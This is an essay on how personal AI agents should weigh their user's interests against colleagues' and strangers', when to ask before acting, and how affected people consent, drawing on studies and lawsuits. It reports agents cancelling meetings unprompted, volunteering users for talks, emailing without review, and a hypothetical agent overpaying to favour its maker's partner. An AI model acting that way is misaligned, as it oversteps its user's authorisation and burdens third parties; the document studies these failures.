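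Loyalty is valuable to users partly because companies that supply agents have interests of their own. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A strict duty of loyalty forbids this. If an agent may give weight to other people's interests, it is harder for the user to tell whether it is being considerate or secretly favouring a commercial partner.

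The best objection is that the law doesn't protect people from small impositions. No law stops Ana's agent from asking 12 people about a projector. Developers' general safety training may not stop it either. Riedl and Desai observe that AI companies have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that this training has focused on harms such as bomb-making instructions and defamation. They argue that computer science has neglected both loyalty and the third parties agents deal with.

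A defender of loyalty can reply that Ana has to work with these people and probably doesn't want to annoy them. A loyal agent would take account of that, so it would give her colleagues' interests some weight for her sake. This is a good answer for a team whose members depend on one another, but a much weaker one for strangers. On the platform that curl used for security reports, for example, a person with a bad reputation could open a new account.

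### Partial weight for other people

A second position is that an agent may favour its user, but only up to a point. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe alignment as a relationship between an assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these at another's expense, for example the user at the expense of society. This definition allows some favouritism but doesn't specify how much.

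In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al., 2022) adds a second term to the agent's reward, based on how well others will be able to do after the agent acts. The designer chooses how much each term counts, and the ratio between them serves the same purpose as w. In a simulation, the designer can specify what the others want, but Ana's agent would have to estimate it from calendars and emails.

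One objection is that any particular weight is arbitrary. Ana's agent emails 12 people at a weight of 0.5 but not at 0.6, and nobody can show that either weight is correct. If the agent's maker chooses the weight without telling her, she also won't know when the agent has put someone else first.

The exact weight given to other people's time matters only in close cases. If a request saved Ana one minute and took 36 minutes of her colleagues' time, it would fail at any weight above 0.03. Asking three people first would pass at every weight up to 1. Before deciding whose time matters more, an agent can also look for a way to help its user that burdens other people less. Its maker could tell users roughly how the agent decides.

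### Counting everyone's time equally

A third position is that a minute should count the same whoever spends it. The example of the 13 colleagues supports this. At any weight below 1, the rule allows some requests that take up more of the group's time than they save. If everyone's agent sends such requests equally often, everyone is worse off. An employer that pays for everyone's time also has a reason to want the agents it provides to count that time equally.

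However, equal weight can work badly when someone is asking for what they are owed. Suppose a shop owes Ana a $15 refund, which she values as much as half an hour of her time, and its staff would need 40 minutes to process the claim. An agent that gave their time the same weight as hers would drop the claim, even though it was justified. It would also discourage people from appealing against a wrong decision whenever the appeal would take an official a long time. Few people would choose an agent that did this.

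The best reply is to apply the rule to favours but not to rights. Ana's colleagues have no particular duty to remember who repaired a projector, but the shop owes her a refund, including the work of processing it. The agent therefore needs some idea of what people owe one another before it counts minutes. It will also often misjudge the minutes, as the AI Village emails show. People who know that it gives their time equal weight also have a reason to exaggerate how busy they are.

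For routine favours among colleagues, equal weight still seems the best starting point, because the people inconvenienced by one request can expect the same treatment when they make their own. Strangers have a stronger claim to be left alone, since they may never get anything in return. When Ana is asking for something she is owed, her agent can put her first, though it should avoid making needless work for others.

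### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closest to the second position. It limits whose instructions Claude should follow, but tells Claude to care about other people too. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to limit the side effects of their actions and to tell the user about them. Microsoft's Cowork asks for its user's approval before actions that involve other people.

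None of these rules sets a value for w, and none would clearly stop the 12 emails. OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules also rely on the user, who benefits from the request, to notice the burden on other people. Ana would probably approve a preview that showed only a polite question about a projector. She might reconsider if it also showed that the email would go to 12 people and take about 36 minutes of their time in total.

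## When an agent should ask its user before acting

An agent that showed Ana a preview of every action would save her very little work, and other people might have to wait for her to answer. A research group in California ran into this problem in 2000, when it let a team of software agents rearrange its meetings.

### Electric Elves

*Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes a system of about 15 agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. It began running around the clock on 1 June 2000. Nine of the agents, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, each represented one person. The others included a flight tracker, a scheduler and two matchmakers that found people who could do a given task.

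The agent Friday estimated where its user was from the user's calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and GPS outside it. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, Friday could postpone it and notify the other attendees through their agents. It could also order lunch by fax and volunteer its user to speak at a research meeting.

### Why waiting for the user failed

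An agent with adjustable autonomy can vary how much it decides by itself, handing some decisions to a person and sometimes taking them back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the agent Friday initially did this. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, or branching sets of rules. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether to ask the user first.

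When the second tree called for asking the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. This rule kept the user in control, but if the user couldn't reply, the other attendees wasted time waiting in the meeting room.

The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday followed the first tree. This worked better until the agents were running all day, every day, when they made some memorable mistakes:

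- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too broadly from earlier examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

The agent that postponed the meeting applied its rule correctly, but its five-minute delays added up to about four hours, and the attendees had to deal with every one. A single long delay would have been much easier on them. The time limit had a different fault, because it forced Friday to guess after five minutes regardless of whether a wrong guess would be trivial or would cancel everyone's meeting.

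### Acting, asking or delaying

The researchers replaced the trees with a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards and penalties. An algorithm then computes a policy, which specifies the best action in every state given what is likely to happen next.

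For each meeting, Friday's MDP had 2,800 states, which recorded such things as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. The policy with the highest expected score had to balance four things:

- the value of holding the meeting, which was higher if the user attended;
- the cost of keeping the other attendees waiting, which rose with time;
- the cost of rescheduling, which depended on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due to start;
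- the cost of contacting the user, which was higher by mobile phone than through a window on the user's computer.

The researchers made the cost of a fourth rescheduling infinite, so no Friday could postpone a meeting 50 times again.

Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of a policy for Friday, the personal agent in their system. Suppose Ana has a Friday, her meeting starts at 10, and she is stuck in traffic and can't answer her phone.

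1. At 9:55 she isn't there, so Friday asks her what to do.
2. At 10:00 she still hasn't arrived, so Friday waits.
3. At 10:05 Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes and informs the others.

The others have lost five minutes, but they now know they can go back to their desks. Ana has more time to reply, and Friday doesn't have to guess whether to cancel. The first version had no way to gain time like this. Scerri and colleagues calculated that asking the user and waiting indefinitely would score very badly regardless of where the user was or how important the meeting was.

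Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. A smaller group continued afterwards. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* reports that most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and that Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own. People sent very few emails about delays any more. The earlier disasters did not recur, and the remaining mistakes were typically ones like asking the user a few minutes too early.

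These are good results, but the researchers were judging a system they had built and were using themselves. The number of postponed meetings also doesn't measure how much time punctual people lost. The researchers assumed in their model that a user who asked for another 15 minutes would then arrive on time, but people who ask for more time may still be late.

### Privacy and punctuality

Friday posted its user's location on a web page. This saved people the trouble of tracking one another down, but users felt they had less privacy. They also worried about the security of the credit card numbers the agents used to order lunch.

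The agents also changed people's habits. Some users began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Colleagues can easily overlook a two-minute delay, but it is much more noticeable when an agent announces it to everyone. The researchers had set a penalty for lateness, and the group adapted to it without ever agreeing on how much lateness was acceptable.

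Users could set some limits of their own. Some forbade their agent, Friday, to move meetings to lunchtime, and users could require it to ask them if they were in the office when a meeting was due to start. But each user's limits applied only to their own agent, so a colleague's Friday could presumably still move a meeting to noon.

### A calculation for one decision

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a simple method for deciding when to ask, used in LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated the probability that a user reading a message wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user or started filling in the appointment, whichever had the highest expected value. Human assistants do something similar when they weigh a visitor's business against what their manager is doing.

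Suppose Ana's agent is about to move a meeting with Ben, Chen and Dana to a time it thinks she wants. It has a 90% chance of being right. Ana gains 10 from a right move and loses 20 from a wrong one. If the agent asks first, she loses 4 in attention and delay, but if it is wrong, she says no and loses nothing else.

| What the agent does | If it is right (90%) | If it is wrong (10%) | Expected value |
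|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, counting only Ana | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Asks first | 10 − 4 = 6 | −4 | 5 |
| Acts, counting everyone | 10 | −20 − 50 = −70 | 2 |

If only Ana's interests count, the agent should go ahead, because acting scores 7 and asking scores 5. But suppose a wrong move also does a total of 50 points of harm to the other three, who rearrange their day for nothing. Acting then scores only 2, so the agent should ask.

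The agent can also use these numbers to work out how sure it must be to act without asking. It must be more than 80% sure if it counts only the effects on Ana, and more than about 94% sure if it counts the effects on everyone. If it multiplies the others' losses by a weight w, as in the rule for the projector email, acting scores 7 − 5w, so asking is better when w is above 0.4.

Horvitz's rule is based only on the value to the user. That was reasonable for LookOut, which filled in an appointment on the user's own screen for the user to check and save, but it is less reasonable for an agent that can send the invitation, because sending it also affects the people invited.

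However, the calculation assumes that nobody else loses anything while Ana decides. If the others can't plan their day until she answers, and they lose more than 3 as a result, acting becomes the better choice again. This problem stranded people in the meeting room in 2000. An agent that needs Ana's approval should therefore ask early, or tell the others that the time is not yet settled.

### What users want to approve

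Several recent studies asked users which decisions they would leave to an agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five tasks and rate each on scales from 1 to 5. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without showing the student the message first. The students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with at most 2.85 for the others.

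The researchers call this **delegation regret**, meaning that the user regrets that the agent acted without authorisation, even if it did the job well. All 20 students mentioned that the email had gone out without a check. One had told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review the message. A user like this does not intend an instruction to send an email as final approval of its wording.

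The task with the highest stakes, choosing which version of an assignment to submit, did not produce the same reaction. The agent only identified the file, so the student could check it before anything happened. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students cared more about whether an action was irreversible and visible to others than about the stakes alone. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in too many ways to prove this. The email task also got the lowest rating for success, so the quality of the email may explain some of the lost trust. The professor was imaginary, so the study doesn't show how it feels to receive such a message.

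He, Piorkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding How Task Dimensions Impact Automation Preferences with a Conversational Task Assistant*, found a similar concern among employees of a large technology company. They interviewed 13 people about tasks they might automate, then asked another 15 to design how an assistant should schedule a meeting and do one other task. Four features of a task affected how much control people wanted:

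- **Process consequence:** what a mistake would cost.
- **Social consequence:** the risk of letting an assistant represent the user to others.
- **Familiarity:** how well the user knew the task and the assistant.
- **Complexity:** how difficult the task was or how much effort it took.

One participant wanted a person to make first contact with every new customer, and another wanted to control how widely the assistant sent messages. He et al. conclude that users should keep control of most automation that involves other people. But they define social consequence as a risk to the user, so their definition doesn't fully cover the effects on recipients. Under it, an email that made Ana look charming but took up 36 minutes of her colleagues' time might count as low-risk.

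A larger survey found more enthusiasm for delegation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much they would automate tasks in nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (automating the whole task), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Mental health and emotional support averaged the lowest, at 1.51. In communication, 25.3% of answers favoured automating the entire task, the highest share in any area.

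Respondents also described how they would like the AI to work, and in 76.8% of the usable answers about appointment scheduling, they asked it to carry out the task itself. One person wanted it to find and coordinate times but get approval before confirming any appointment. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and say that participants often favoured it. "Often" may overstate how many people thought of approval unprompted, since only 8.8% of all usable answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, choice or final authority.

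The students' reaction is probably a better guide than the survey to what people want when an agent is about to send something. The students had just watched an agent email a professor, whereas the survey's respondents were imagining one, and it is easier to approve of an AI handling your messages in the abstract than after it has done so.

Survey respondents also reported how much each task affected the well-being of people they cared about. After allowing for other factors, their answers did not predict how much automation they wanted. This is a reason not to assume that users' preferences will protect the people their agents deal with. It doesn't show that users are indifferent to others, because the question didn't cover whether the agent might harm anyone, and the people a user cares about may not include Eli.

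### Permission to use calendars and email

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, examines the earlier decision of what an agent may share. The study's 205 participants trained an imaginary assistant by deciding whether it could pass particular information to tools such as a calendar or an email program, and whether it should ask again next time.

| Work tool | Always share | Share, but ask next time | Don't share, but ask next time | Never share |
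|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Email | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |

People were more cautious about email, but for both tools they most often chose to share and be asked again. They were not very good at spotting unnecessary requests. When they mistakenly thought the assistant needed information, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

Wu and colleagues then built a program that predicts users' answers from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, so it could spare users many questions. But the program predicts only what the user would allow. Ana's work calendar also contains information about her colleagues, who might answer differently.

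### Approval fatigue

Users may want to approve anything that reaches other people, but they stop reading the questions if an agent asks every time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this **approval fatigue**. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents ask permission to run commands and change files.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If Ana's agent is right 90% of the time, she should approve 90% of its requests even if she reads each one in full.

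The software company blog Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the reviewer as part of Claude Code. But the decline over a session fits the accounts of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

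In the calculation for Ana's meeting, asking scored 5 because she caught every error. When everyone's losses are counted, asking is better than acting only if she catches more than about 57% of errors. If she caught only 13.6%, asking would score about −1, worse than letting the agent act, because the agent would interrupt her and most of its mistakes would still affect everyone.

Users who tire of approval requests often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the requests didn't make clear what the action would do. An agent that learns from its user's approvals may make the problem worse, because it can treat approvals given out of weariness as consent to similar actions.

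### Fewer and better questions

Developers have tried several ways to reduce the number of approval requests, including running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can work without affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. Sandboxing helps much less with invitations and emails, because they have to leave the sandbox to be of any use.

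An automatic reviewer can replace many requests for permission, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users may have little or no control over it. Users of commercial agents often have to choose between such a reviewer and constant questions. A reviewer that looks for dangerous commands might also not flag a polite email to 12 people.

Choosing better moments to ask is more promising. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they should save the most time overall. It weighs the time a user spends checking against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work. In a trial with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time than when users checked only at the end, and 39 participants preferred the model's timing. But the model counts only the user's time and assumes the agent can redo its work. An agent can't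 take back an email after the recipient has read it, and can only send a second one to correct it.

Users may also pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, although this may partly be because a plan contains more to disagree with. A personal agent's plan has to include the people it affects. Ana could approve "Find an hour this week" without learning that Eli's one-to-one will have to move. "Invite Ben, Chen and Dana for Friday at 9, and ask Eli to meet at 11 instead" would show her that change before she approves it.

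Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* profiles a satisfied customer, an engineer called Kai, who lets Claude Code work without step-by-step approval on all his own coding but checks each review it does of other teams' code. One customer's habit proves little, but this one is sensible because it puts his attention where a mistake would affect someone else. A personal agent could likewise search, compare and draft freely, then ask before anything reaches another person. It could skip asking for routine messages that commit nobody and are easy to correct.

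### Why Ana's approval isn't Dana's

Even an attentive user can't catch every mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose the agent asks Ana, "Invite Ben, Chen and Dana for Thursday at 4?" Ana can see that Dana is busy then, but not that Dana has a hospital appointment. Ana can tell whether Thursday suits her and whether the invitation reads well, but she doesn't know what Dana would have to miss to accept, so asking Ana doesn't prevent the error.

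More information would not fully solve this. If Ana knew about the appointment and approved the invitation anyway, she would be deciding that her meeting mattered more, and Dana still would not have agreed. Ana can give permission for what the agent does with her own time, account and reputation, and she takes responsibility for a message by approving it. But she cannot give permission on Dana's behalf for what affects Dana's health or afternoon, however many times the agent asks her.

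Colleagues who share calendars expect invitations, so Ana doesn't need special permission to send Dana an ordinary one, which Dana can decline. Some other things she might approve do need permission. If she approves an email that tells a client about Ben's sick leave and promises his figures by Thursday, the client will read it before Ben has any say.

Before it settles on Thursday, the agent can therefore ask Ana whether the meeting is important enough to trouble Dana about. If Ana says yes, it can ask Dana whether her appointment can move.

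## Whether other people have agreed to deal with the agent

Suppose Ana's agent asks Dana whether her Thursday appointment can move, and Dana replies, "Yes, the hospital can see me at 2 instead." She has agreed to the meeting, but not necessarily to arrange her week with a piece of software or to let it keep a record of her hospital visit.

### Three things a person can agree to

An affected person may consent to any of the following without consenting to the others:

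- **The meeting.** Dana agrees to give up the hour.
- **Dealing with the agent.** Dana agrees to make the arrangements with Ana's software instead of with Ana.
- **The use of her information.** Dana agrees that the agent may read, keep or pass on what she writes and what her calendar contains.

Ben might be glad to attend Ana's meeting but want to hear from her rather than her agent. Chen might prefer the agent because it answers immediately, but object to it keeping his messages. Calendar programs let people respond only to the meeting itself. If Ben clicks "decline" because he dislikes dealing with an agent, Ana will probably think he is busy.

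Consent to the use of information is the easiest to overlook, because the agent can use someone's information without contacting them. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that imitates one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. They note that commercial assistants now connect to personal message archives, and that the strongest public objection to one such product was that the other people in the conversations had never agreed to it. When Ana connects her mailbox to her agent, it can read messages Dana sent her years before the agent existed.

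### Five conditions for consent

Affirmative consent is the principle that a person must ask for and get someone's willing approval before interacting with them. Silence or a lack of resistance doesn't count as approval. Feminist activists and scholars developed the principle to prevent sexual assault, and Antioch College in the United States adopted it as a rule in 1991. *Yes* (Im, Dimond and colleagues, 2021) applies it to social platforms and sets out five conditions. Ana's invitation to Dana for Thursday at 4 shows what each condition would require of a calendar.

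Im and colleagues say consent must be **voluntary**, meaning freely given and enthusiastic. Dana can decline, but she may not feel free to if Ana is senior to her. Enthusiasm is too much to expect at work, where people willingly attend meetings they don't look forward to, so a willing yes should be enough. Im and colleagues also point out that an "active" status on a social platform doesn't show whom a person wants to talk to. A free hour in Dana's calendar doesn't show that either.

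Consent must be **informed**, which means people need correct information in a form they can use. Before Dana can agree to a meeting, she has to know its purpose, its length and who will be there. If Ana's agent is arranging it, Dana also has to know that before she can agree to deal with the agent. She may get all the meeting details from an ordinary invitation in Ana's name without learning that an agent is involved.

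Consent is **revertible** if people can withdraw it at any time. Dana can change her acceptance to a refusal, but she can't get back a hospital slot she has given up or withdraw information the agent has already passed to someone else.

Consent to one action or one person doesn't extend to other actions or people. If Dana accepts a meeting on Thursday at 4, she hasn't agreed to repeat it weekly, move it to Friday later or have the discussion recorded.

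Consent must be **unburdensome**, meaning that neither consenting nor refusing takes so much effort that people say yes when they would rather say no. An invitation fails this condition if Dana can accept with one click but has to give a reason and suggest three other times to decline. Repeated reminders can have the same effect.

The framework is theoretical, and Im and colleagues did not test whether people fare better on platforms built around it. It is useful here mainly because it shows that Dana's yes can be a valid promise to attend, which Ana may rely on, without being consent to anything Ana's agent does with the reply.

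### Sending an agent and receiving one

*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence about consent to dealing with an agent, because the same people answered questions about both sides of the exchange. It analyses answers from 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love, 2,385 of whom used a Russian form and 232 an English one. In November and December 2025, the platform showed them mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches for them.

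Two of the seven attitude questions matter most. One asked how respondents would feel if their agent talked with a potential partner while they were away. They could answer that they wanted to try it, might try it or didn't want an agent responding for them. The other asked how they would feel if someone else's AI agent responded to them. They could answer that they would engage with it, might engage, found it weird and wanted only a real person, or would react negatively. The researchers combined the last two answers, so each question had three levels.

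On these levels, 40.7% of respondents rated sending an agent above dealing with someone else's, and only 2.1% did the opposite. The rest rated both the same. Of all respondents, 36.1% rejected both and only 11.0% were fully in favour of both.

Leshchikova and colleagues then fitted a graded response model, a standard tool in psychological testing, to the 2,499 complete responses. The model gives each person a score for receptivity, or openness to agents, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It also gives each answer a threshold, which is the score at which a person has a 50% chance of choosing that answer or a more favourable one. The formula is

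**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

where θ is the person's receptivity, b is the threshold and a is how sharply the answer separates more receptive people from less receptive ones.

A person of average receptivity has about an 83% chance of being at least open to sending an agent, but only about a 29% chance of being at least open to dealing with someone else's. These percentages are calculated from the study's thresholds and values of a. For sending an agent, the threshold for "might try" or better was −0.38 and a was 4.20. For dealing with someone else's, the threshold for "might engage" or better was +0.32 and a was 2.82. The threshold for definitely engaging was higher, at +1.39.

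The researchers scored willingness to send and willingness to receive separately. The two scores were very closely correlated (0.92), but using both fitted the answers better than using a single score. The gap between the thresholds was 0.71 standard deviations before rounding, and still 0.68 when the researchers put everything on a single scale. They call about a quarter of users "asymmetric delegators". Of these, 98% wanted to try an agent or might try one, but only 10% would fully engage with an agent that contacted them.

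### What two rules would change

Leshchikova and colleagues used the model to simulate contacts between randomly paired users. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts only definite answers, and the higher figure also counts each "might" as half an answer.

| Rule | Pairings in which one person would send an agent and the other would engage | Agent contacts that the recipient would engage with |
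|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.4% to 12.8% | 11.6% to 25.6% |
| Reciprocity: people may send an agent only if they would probably engage with one | 2.0% to 4.6% | 11.6% to 25.6% |
| Routing: agents contact only the most receptive quarter of users | 3.7% to 8.0% | 39.4% to 64.0% |

The reciprocity rule excluded 65% of likely senders and cut successful contacts by more than half. The remaining contacts were no more welcome, because the recipients were the same people as before. The rule is fair in that nobody can send an agent if they wouldn't accept one, but it does little for a recipient who wants no agents at all.

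Routing worked much better for recipients. Agents did not contact three-quarters of users, but still made about 60% to 85% of the successful contacts. The researchers also checked whether they could identify receptive people without using their answers to the question about engaging with an agent. The quarter of users they selected this way were still 3.1 times as likely as the average user to say they would definitely engage.

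Both rules would need changes in an office. If Ana needs Dana in particular, she can't invite someone more receptive instead, although her agent could leave the invitation for her to write. For favours that anyone could do, routing would send most requests to whoever minds least, and that person might soon become less willing. Reciprocity can also be unequal, because Ana can accept other people's agents without effort if her own agent answers them, while a colleague who has no agent must answer hers by hand.

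### Why colleagues may feel differently from dating matches

The respondents judged mock-ups, so their answers may not predict what they would do with a real agent. They also chose to take the survey, and they all used one platform. The two main questions differed in wording as well as in who sent the agent, so the wording may account for some of the gap.

The setting matters even more. People on a dating platform want the conversation itself, so an agent takes away part of what they came for. Few people value an exchange about whether Thursday at 4 is free, so colleagues may be happier to leave it to software. A second survey of 2,894 users supports this distinction, as fewer were interested in AI tips for their conversations (62.4%) than in AI-written profile summaries (78.6%). By that reasoning, Eli might accept an agent that moves his one-to-one with Ana but not one that discusses his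 performance.

But colleagues have less freedom to refuse. A dating user can ignore an agent and choose another match, whereas Eli can't choose another manager. Office workers might therefore engage with agents more often than dating users do, but want them less. Leshchikova and colleagues suspect that the gap between sending and receiving exists in other settings, with recruiting the closest parallel. That seems likely, but the numbers from dating users shouldn't be applied to workplaces until someone asks employees the same questions.

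### Permission in advance, by custom and by silence

Colleagues who work together every day can't negotiate consent for each message. One solution is standing permission, which a person gives once for a class of future actions. Chen might tell Ana's agent, "You can book me for up to half an hour on any free afternoon." This meets the five conditions well because Chen chose the limits, knows what he has allowed, and can withdraw the permission just by saying so.

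Standing permission causes problems when it stays in force after the facts it was based on have changed. Chen's permission for the agent to book meetings doesn't cover recording them if the agent later gains that ability. The permission also doesn't cover Ana's successor if Ana hands the agent over. An expiry date and a short reminder of what Chen agreed to would help.

More often, people infer permission from custom. Where colleagues routinely send one another meeting requests without discussion, as they did at Microsoft in the 1990s, Ana's agent may send Dana an ordinary invitation without asking. But that custom developed among people who wrote their own invitations, so it doesn't cover everything an agent might do with the answer. People may also tolerate a custom they wouldn't choose. Many of those Microsoft employees had felt pressure from colleagues to use the calendar at all.

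Silence is even weaker evidence of agreement. Dana may not have seen the message, may still be deciding, or may hope the agent will give up. If the agent writes "If I don't hear from you, I'll assume Thursday works", she has to reply to avoid being committed. The agent can safely treat silence as a no instead: "If I don't hear from you by noon, I'll release the hour." Then the most Dana can lose by ignoring the message is the meeting.

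### When saying no is difficult

Suppose Ana is Ben's manager and her agent books him for Monday at 9. She has the authority to call him to a meeting during working hours, so she doesn't need his consent in the way a stranger would, and the agent shouldn't describe his acceptance as a free choice. Im and colleagues accept that software can't remove every imbalance of power. They give the example of blocking an annoying boss on a social platform, which is hard however good the software is.

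Ana's authority also has limits, and it doesn't obviously let her agent read a medical note in Ben's calendar or fill his evenings. If Ben always accepts because Ana is his manager, an agent that learns from experience may conclude that his time is flexible and move his appointments first, so it should give little weight to a junior employee's record of accepting. It can also make refusal easier by asking, "Is there anything at 9 that you'd have to give up?" before it sends the invitation.

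In a different case, the only way to reach Ana is through her agent. Farah, the supplier, would rather write to Ana directly, but she loses the customer if she refuses to deal with the agent, so her consent is hardly voluntary. Ana could answer that executives have always had gatekeepers, and that nobody is entitled to her personal attention. That is fair when Farah wants to sell her something new, but much weaker when Ana owes her something, such as payment of an overdue invoice or a decision on a complaint. Ana shouldn't make Farah hand information to a software company to pursue what she is owed. An address that Ana reads herself once a day would be enough, as long as messages there don't wait for weeks.

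The last difficulty arises in groups, when Ben and Chen are happy to deal with Ana's agent but Dana objects. To schedule a meeting, the agent can write to Ben and Chen while Ana writes to Dana herself. If every objector had a veto over the whole arrangement, a meeting of 30 people might never happen. But some actions affect everyone present. If an AI tool transcribes a conversation among the four of them, it captures Dana's words, and the others' agreement doesn't replace hers. Some corporate lawyers have dealt with this by ejecting AI notetakers before meetings start, according to a New York Times report cited in PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

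### AI meeting recorders and the law

An AI meeting recorder, or notetaker, transcribes a call and usually writes a summary. One participant switches it on, and it records everyone. Products differ in the notice they give other participants, according to the law firm MoFo. Some let only the host or subscriber control the recorder, while others let any participant pause or stop it, which gives everyone at least some power to withdraw.

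American recording laws differ on how many people must agree. Federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived manual page, that consent can be implied, but it gives no protection if the recording is made to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) is stricter and makes it a crime to record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties, with a fine of up to $2,500 or up to a year in jail for a first offence.

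The California section doesn't treat a conversation as confidential if the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. This protection could therefore weaken if recorders become common, because a company might argue that everyone on a video call should expect one, even though nobody was asked for consent.

The leading case concerns Otter.ai, whose notetaker can join Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams meetings. The first suit, which Michigan Public (2025) reported in August, accuses the company of recording people by default without asking them and of using the recordings to improve its AI. The lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account. O'Connell notes in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that Otter tells account holders in its terms to make sure they have the necessary permissions, which leaves them to obtain everyone else's consent.

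Otter argued that it merely acts for the account holder or host. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose refused to dismiss the main claims. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), she found it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, because the plaintiffs allege that it kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the claims under the federal and California wiretap laws and Illinois's biometric privacy law survived. Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. She did not decide whether Otter broke any law.

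The federal claim is less certain because the user who switched on the recorder had consented. O'Connell reports that Lee found it plausible that Otter had a tortious purpose, which would remove the protection of that consent. The Justice Department's criminal division holds that this purpose must be more than a wish to record secretly. Other courts have reached different results on similar tools. In January 2026 a court dismissed a federal claim over RingCentral's AI analysis of a dental patient's calls because it considered the analysis part of the company's ordinary business. The National Law Review reports that the patient then amended her complaint.

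Several newer complaints concern what people knew they were agreeing to. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit by a woman who phoned a restaurant and heard that the call would be recorded. She argues that the notice didn't mention that an AI company, SoundHound, would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes. Another suit concerns Granola, a notetaker that captures sound from the user's computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. Granola can notify the other participants, but allegedly only if the user turns this on. By default on some plans, it also allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models. The user can opt out of this, but participants without an account cannot.

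These cases concern live conversations, so they may offer little help to someone whose old emails an agent reads. In a case about Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet, a court ruled in July 2026 that the plaintiffs couldn't seek an order against Google, partly because they could switch the features off. Dana can't do that for Ana's account. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

### Asking everyone would also be a burden

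An agent that had to obtain all three kinds of consent before every action would be a nuisance. Suppose that before inviting ten people to a meeting, Ana's agent asks each of them whether it may write to them and whether it may keep their answers. At half a minute per question, the group would spend a total of ten minutes answering before seeing an invitation they could have declined in seconds. People would also soon agree without reading, as users do when their own agents ask for approval too often. Im and colleagues concede that requiring consent everywhere would impose "extraordinary costs" on users.

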